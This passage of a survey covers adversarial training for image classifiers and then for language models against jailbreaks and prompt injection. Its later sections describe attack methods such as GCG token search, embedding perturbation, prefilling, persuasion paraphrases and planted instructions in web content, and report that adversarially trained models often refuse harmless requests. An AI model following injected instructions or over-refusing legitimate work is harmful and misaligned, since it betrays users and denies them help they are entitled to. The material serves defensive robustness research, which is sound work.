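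Later work replaced the extra photographs with generated images. In 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues generated millions of labelled CIFAR-10 images with a recent diffusion model, a type of model that learns to turn random noise into pictures resembling its training images. The diffusion model had learned only from the same 50,000 pictures, but its output gave the classifier far more varied training data and reduced overfitting. On the RobustBench leaderboard, their network with about 36 million parameters, trained with 20 million generated images, has 67.3% robust accuracy and 92.4% accuracy on unaltered images. Their largest network, with about 267 million parameters and 50 million generated images, reached 70.7% robust accuracy.

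| CIFAR-10 network | Main change | Unaltered | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | PGD training | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES, 2019 | Separate stability term | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Rice and colleagues, 2020 | Early stopping | 85.3% | 53.4% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 500,000 extra photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Zekai Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 20 million generated images | 92.4% | 67.3% |

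The gains came mostly from data, and the largest ones improved both columns. The rows use different network designs, so size also contributed, but it cannot explain the last row. The network in that row beat the one from Mądry and colleagues by 23 points with fewer parameters than their roughly 46 million.

### A predicted ceiling

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks while varying network size, the number of images and the quality of the generated images, then fitted curves that predict robust accuracy from these quantities. The curves showed that earlier record-setting models had used computation inefficiently. By balancing these quantities better, the researchers beat the previous best result with 20% less computation in training and 70% less when running the trained network. Their largest network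 reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack.

The same curves predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will rise slowly and level off near 90%, however much computation goes into training. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy also levels off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer look like their original class. Changes within an L∞ budget of 8/255 usually don't mislead a person, but they can make an already ambiguous 32-by-32-pixel picture look like something else.

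If that estimate is right, 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark, and some of the remaining errors are faults of the test. But the human study was small, and the prediction extrapolates from current methods, so a new training method could follow a different curve. The gap between 74% and 90% is also a real shortfall, since people still recognise most of the images in it.

### The best scores in late 2026

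Croce, Hein and colleagues started RobustBench in 2021 to compare defences under AutoAttack, with restrictions on which models may enter. It also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved against each model. This matters for the current records because several top entries use MeanSparse, which removes small variations around the mean from a trained network's internal values. That makes the network flat in places and can hide gradients.

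On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists the largest network of Zekai Wang and colleagues at 42.7% robust accuracy. Adding MeanSparse to that network raised its accuracy under AutoAttack to 44.8%, but an adaptive attack with BPDA reduced its accuracy to 42.3%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. A MeanSparse network on CIFAR-10 similarly fell from 72.1% to 68.9%. The gains from MeanSparse in the table below may therefore be partly or wholly due to gradient masking.

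| Dataset and L∞ budget | Without MeanSparse: unaltered | Without MeanSparse: AutoAttack | With MeanSparse: unaltered | With MeanSparse: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | about 94% | about 74% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.9% | 59.6% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The MeanSparse figures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which describes these networks as the most robust on their leaderboards. The ImageNet figures without MeanSparse are the best that Boytsov and colleagues found on RobustBench in their 2024 paper. For CIFAR-10, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the unmodified network of Bartoldson and colleagues first, which is consistent with ranking networks by their lowest known accuracy. When Bunzel compiled the figures in July 2026, the newest RobustBench model was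 from 2024, so progress on this leaderboard has been slow.

The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR-10 budget and a quarter of the one Tramèr and colleagues used for ensemble training in 2017. The 59.6% is still a large change from 2018, when Athalye and colleagues noted that adversarial training had been difficult at ImageNet's scale.

The CIFAR-10 record took a lot of computation. Its network, a WideResNet-94-16, has about 366 million parameters, eight times as many as the network of Mądry and colleagues. Based on a count of its layers, one forward pass takes about 54 billion multiplications, compared with about 7 billion for the earlier network. Training also uses ten attack steps per image instead of seven, so each training image takes roughly ten times as much computation in total. The training set has about 300 million generated images, compared with 50,000 photographs. The ImageNet record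 belongs to Swin-L, a vision transformer with about 200 million parameters.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) reports a higher CIFAR-10 score without any adversarial training. Its randomised network kept 76.6% accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack's version for random defences, which averages 20 gradients per step. That version contains only gradient attacks, and Boytsov and colleagues' ensembles passed this kind of test with almost no real robustness. The 76.6% is therefore not comparable with the 74% of a fixed network. Accuracy under an attack designed around the new network's mechanism would be much stronger evidence.

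### The cost in clean accuracy

Min-max training has always lowered accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy). In 2017 the wide CIFAR-10 network lost 7.9 points. One explanation is that ordinary networks rely on many weak features that are useful on average but easy to change. In Tramèr and Boneh's example, these features together give almost 98% accuracy, but a classifier that resists L∞ changes has to rely on a single strong feature. If that feature is right 90% of the time, accuracy falls by about eight points, and more data or computation can't recover them. Tsipras and colleagues used a similar construction in 2019 to argue that the trade-off can be inherent.

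Real images need not behave like that example, and other researchers have argued that better training can reconcile clean and robust accuracy. The results with extra images partly support them, since both accuracies rose together. But Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones and found that no robust model matched the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model on its dataset. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the robust models lost an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 under L∞, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The average loss was 3.5 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained against L2 changes of 0.5.

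The averages include many old models. The table gives the mean clean accuracy of the robust models by year of publication, with the best ordinary model up to that year.

| Year | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10, best ordinary | ImageNet, robust | ImageNet, best ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 87.0% | 99.4% | 62.6% | 87.5% |
| 2020 | 84.6% | 99.5% | 60.3% | 90.2% |
| 2022 | 87.5% | 99.5% | 72.6% | 91.0% |
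| 2023 | 93.2% | 99.5% | 75.9% | 91.0% |
| 2024 | 91.4% | 99.5% | 77.4% | 91.0% |

Between 2019 and 2024, the accuracy gap between the best ordinary models and robust ones shrank from about 12 points to 8 on CIFAR-10 and from 25 to 14 on ImageNet. These gaps overstate how much accuracy robustness itself takes away, because the best ordinary models often use very different designs and far more data. Comparing similar designs can understate the loss. The most robust CIFAR-10 network is only about two points less accurate than a typical ordinary WideResNet, but it trained on a huge number of generated images and the ordinary one did not. For the largest WideResNets, Bunzel also had to use published results from a much smaller network.

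A defender can recover some clean accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. One RobustBench entry uses a third network to control how their outputs are mixed. On CIFAR-10 it has 95.2% clean accuracy, higher than the most robust networks, and 68.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, about six points below the record. Every prediction requires running all three networks.

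## Min-max training of language models, 2024 to 2026

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for prompts, called jailbreaks, that get a harmful reply anyway. Simple forms of adversarial training failed to stop jailbreaks in 2023. From 2024, several groups had more success with a version of the saddle-point objective. They searched for the change to a request that best overcame the refusal, then trained the model to refuse despite it.

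### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD can brighten a pixel slightly, but an attacker who edits text has to swap whole tokens, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which swaps will help. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a request. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known method for searching these possibilities, adds a string of tokens and improves it by repeated swaps. It takes about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters.

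Text also has no agreed perturbation set. The set could contain every added string of a certain length, or every paraphrase of the request. A paraphrase can change every word and still ask for the same thing, so the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of whether the request is still harmful.

Finally, the loss has to cover a whole reply instead of one label, and there are countless harmful replies and countless acceptable refusals. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, pair each harmful request x with one refusal y and one harmful reply ŷ. The attack looks for the change δ that makes ŷ most likely, and training then minimises

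−log f(y | x + δ) + log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(y′ | x′)

Here f is the probability that the model gives to a reply. The first term trains the model toward the refusal, and the second trains it away from the harmful reply ŷ. The third term uses ordinary conversations, with prompts x′ and replies y′. Without it, a model can reach a low loss by refusing everything, much as the small MNIST networks under PGD training gave every digit the same label. The attack maximises the probability of ŷ rather than the whole training loss, so this is only approximately a min-max problem.

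### Training on attack text

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced robust refusal dynamic defence (R2D2) in *HarmBench* (2024), together with a benchmark of harmful requests. R2D2 trains on GCG attacks. To save time, it keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and goes on improving them instead of starting each one from scratch:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
2. Improve each with five GCG steps against the current model.
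3. Compute the toward and away losses on these prompts, and the ordinary loss on harmless conversations.
4. Update the model.
5. After every 50 updates, reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

Training took 500 updates and 16 hours on eight GPUs. The table compares the resulting model with Zephyr 7B, which was built on the same base without safety training. An attack's success rate is the share of harmful requests for which it obtains a harmful reply. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to rewrite the request based on the target's replies.

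| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, used in training | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoPrompt, another token search | 60.5% | 5.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 lowered the success rate of GCG by 64 points but that of TAP by only 6. Mazeika and colleagues noted that gains were smaller on attacks unlike GCG, and suggested that training may need to include several kinds of attack.

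They also reported little loss of general ability, but Xhonneux and colleagues found a serious problem. They gave the model 40 harmless commands phrased in the same style as the harmful requests, and it answered only 42.5% of them. It refused to tell a story when ordered to, but told one when asked politely. The model had partly learned to refuse requests because of their grammatical form, a shortcut like the threshold filters in the MNIST network. It also had some defence beyond this shortcut, since it complied with only 12.5% of the harmful requests that Xhonneux and colleagues reworded politely.

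### Perturbing word embeddings

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them almost as it does on pixels. The method of Xhonneux and colleagues, continuous adversarial training (CAT), works as follows:

1. Take a harmful request and look up the embeddings of its tokens.
2. Compute the gradient of log f(ŷ | x + δ) with respect to the embeddings, and take a step that makes the harmful reply more likely.
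3. Keep the change to each embedding within an L2 budget. For Mistral 7B, this was 5% of the average length of an embedding.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps.
5. Hold the changes fixed and update the model on the three-part loss, with seven ordinary conversations for each harmful request.

The away term can fall without limit, so they sharply reduced its weight beyond a cut-off. Without this change, the term dominated training and the models stopped answering harmless requests.

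Each adversarial example takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that training as a whole takes less computation by a factor of at least 299. They assume 2,000 updates for R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500, so the true factor may be closer to 75.

The perturbed embeddings generally don't match any real tokens, so nobody could type them into a chatbot. Every text attack is therefore a type that CAT did not train on.

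| Model | GCG, before and after | PAIR, before and after | Harmless requests answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% |

Robustness carried over well to GCG but much less to PAIR. Xhonneux and colleagues report the loss instead of a success rate for the embedding attack itself. The trained models resisted this attack better than the originals within the training budget, but it broke every model when used without a budget, which suggests that the gradients were still useful to an attacker. CAT therefore offers little protection against an attacker who has the model's parameters and can feed it altered embeddings.

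They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and propose the first as a low-compute substitute for the second. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated the correlation from only four data points. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical bound on how far such robustness generalises.

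Robustness also depends on the loss. In a variant called CAPO, Xhonneux and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model being trained gave the two replies with those the original model gave them. On Phi-3-mini, CAPO reduced the success rates of both GCG and PAIR to zero, and the model still answered 90% of the harmless requests. On Gemma, CAPO lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 percentage points when training used one attack step and by 52.5 when it used ten. However, Xhonneux and colleagues tested the one-step version only with GCG, and one-step training on images had also looked good against some attacks.

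### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the network. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, reasoned that later layers represent more abstract features than the input does, so training there might remove a harmful behaviour more thoroughly. Their method changes the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer:

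1. Run the model on a harmful request, and add a change to the activations at four evenly spaced layers. Change only the positions that belong to the request, not the reply.
2. Use PGD to adjust all four changes together so that the harmful reply becomes more likely, with a separate L2 budget for each layer.
3. Hold the changes fixed and train the model to refuse despite them.
4. On harmless conversations, penalise the model for moving away from its original outputs.

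They combined this with embedding attacks. The table gives success rates on Llama 3 8B, which had safety training from the start. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply.

| Attack | Original | Refusal training without attacks | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
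| Many-shot prompts with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The training included none of these attacks, but all of them became less successful. Refusal training without any attack achieved most of the gain, except against PAIR, which it made more successful.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that the model still answered 99.8% of their harmless requests. *MixAT* (2025) reports far more refusals from the released Llama 3 model. It answered 63.6% of XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to catch excessive refusals, compared with 98.0% for the original. Paraphrased harmful requests also succeeded against the released model 22.5% of the time.

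### Combining kinds of attack

MixAT trains on text and embedding attacks at once. In about half of the training batches, it replaces each harmful request with a paraphrase that uses one of 40 persuasion strategies. It then perturbs the embeddings of the requests in every batch, paraphrased or not, as CAT does. The perturbation set thus consists of every paraphrase and the small region of embeddings around it.

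The table gives results for Zephyr 7B on 40 harmful requests. "At least one" is the share of requests for which any of seven attacks succeeded, the counterpart of union accuracy for images. The last column uses XSTest.

| Trained on | GCG | Paraphrases | PAIR | At least one | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| GCG (R2D2) | 0.0% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
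| Embeddings (CAT) | 5.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Both (MixAT) | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| Both, plus some GCG | 2.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Like image classifiers, language models mainly resist the kinds of attack they were trained on. Training on GCG stopped GCG, but paraphrases still succeeded 65% of the time. Training on paraphrases had roughly the opposite result. A model trained on both can resist both, as with L1 and L∞ changes to images. MixAT also resisted PAIR, which it had not trained on, so a varied training set gave some protection against attacks outside it.

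Combining the attacks on the same request worked better than alternating between them. With alternation, at least one attack succeeded on 22.5% of requests, and the model answered only 47.2% of harmless requests.

The MixAT researchers also tried computing all training attacks on the original, fixed model, which resembles ensemble training more than min-max training. The at-least-one rate rose to 25% on Zephyr and 52.5% on Llama 3 8B, about twice the rates with attacks computed on the current model. Attacks on the model in training were therefore much more useful, as Mądry and colleagues had argued for images.

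Adversarially trained models still refuse many harmless requests. On Qwen2.5 32B, the largest model tested, MixAT lowered the at-least-one rate from 100% to 7.5%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 98.8% to 47.2%. The number of refusals is also hard to predict. Three training runs on Zephyr gave the same at-least-one rate, but the resulting models answered 88%, 74% and 63% of the harmless requests.

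### Prompt injection and learned attackers

AI agents read web pages, emails and files that other people control. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in this material, hoping the agent will follow them. Refusing the user's task is not a defence, because the agent still has to finish it.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model trained to write prompt injections. The attacker was rewarded for each successful injection, while a group of defender models was rewarded for resisting the injections and completing their tasks. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. This method resembles ensemble training in that the attacker's parameters stay fixed, and the Madry defence in that the attacker can adapt to its target, here by adjusting its prompts to the target's replies. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against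 prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes earlier work with learned attackers on a browser agent.

GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of direct injections from GPT-Red, the attacker it was trained against. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, GPT-5.6 improved by a factor of six over the company's best model from four months earlier. The success rate of one class of attack, found by an early version of GPT-Red, fell from over 95% on GPT-5.1 to under 10%. OpenAI reports no loss of capability and no excessive refusals, but gives no figures. It also says that further training of attackers keeps uncovering new threats.

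*AdvSim2Real* (2026) trained web agents against learned attackers in a simulated web and also tested them against Kimi-K3, a strong language model that had played no part in training. Before adversarial training, the agent completed 74.9% of its tasks without an attack, 48.1% against the learned attackers and 23.0% against Kimi-K3. Training raised the completion rate against Kimi-K3 by only 7.7 points. Some of that gain may reflect better task completion in general, because the untrained agent ran out of allowed actions in 28% of the attacked tasks and the trained agents in about 15%.

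*SecPO* (2026) reports better results on attacks outside the training set. An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, trained only on weak injections, and the best of three adaptive attacks succeeded against it 94.0% of the time. SecPO trains on much stronger injections, each the best of 240 attempts by PAIR, and the best of the three attacks succeeds against it 13.3% of the time. SecPO also changes the loss, so the stronger training attacks may not account for the whole gain. Still, Meta-SecAlign's failure resembles that of FGSM training, which also taught networks to resist only a weak attack.

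### Where the comparison with images breaks down

Researchers test image defences against changes up to a stated size, ε, but text attackers can write anything and try repeatedly. When the MixAT researchers sampled ten replies to each attack on their Llama 3 model, raising the randomness of the replies hardly changed the average success rate, but it made at least one of the ten more likely to be harmful. Researchers therefore need to state the number of attempts when they report a success rate for text attacks, much as they state ε when they report robust accuracy.

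The measurements are also far noisier. In three runs against the same CAT-trained Zephyr, PAIR succeeded 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of the time. Results for R2D2 differ even more between studies. PAIR's success rate against it was 7.5% in the MixAT study and 48.0% in HarmBench, while Xhonneux and colleagues give 60% in one table and 40% in their text. The studies used different test requests, and the 7.5% probably also reflects a weaker version of PAIR. The MixAT comparison is therefore not reliable evidence that R2D2 resists PAIR, but R2D2's weakness against paraphrases there is consistent with the original finding.

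Successful attacks are also harder to count accurately for text than for images, because an image has a known label, while another language model usually classifies replies as harmful or harmless. Sheshadri and colleagues checked some of these classifications by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks marked as successful had failed. These mistakes make a defence look weaker than it is, and weak attacks make it look stronger, so a measured success rate for text is not a reliable upper or lower bound.
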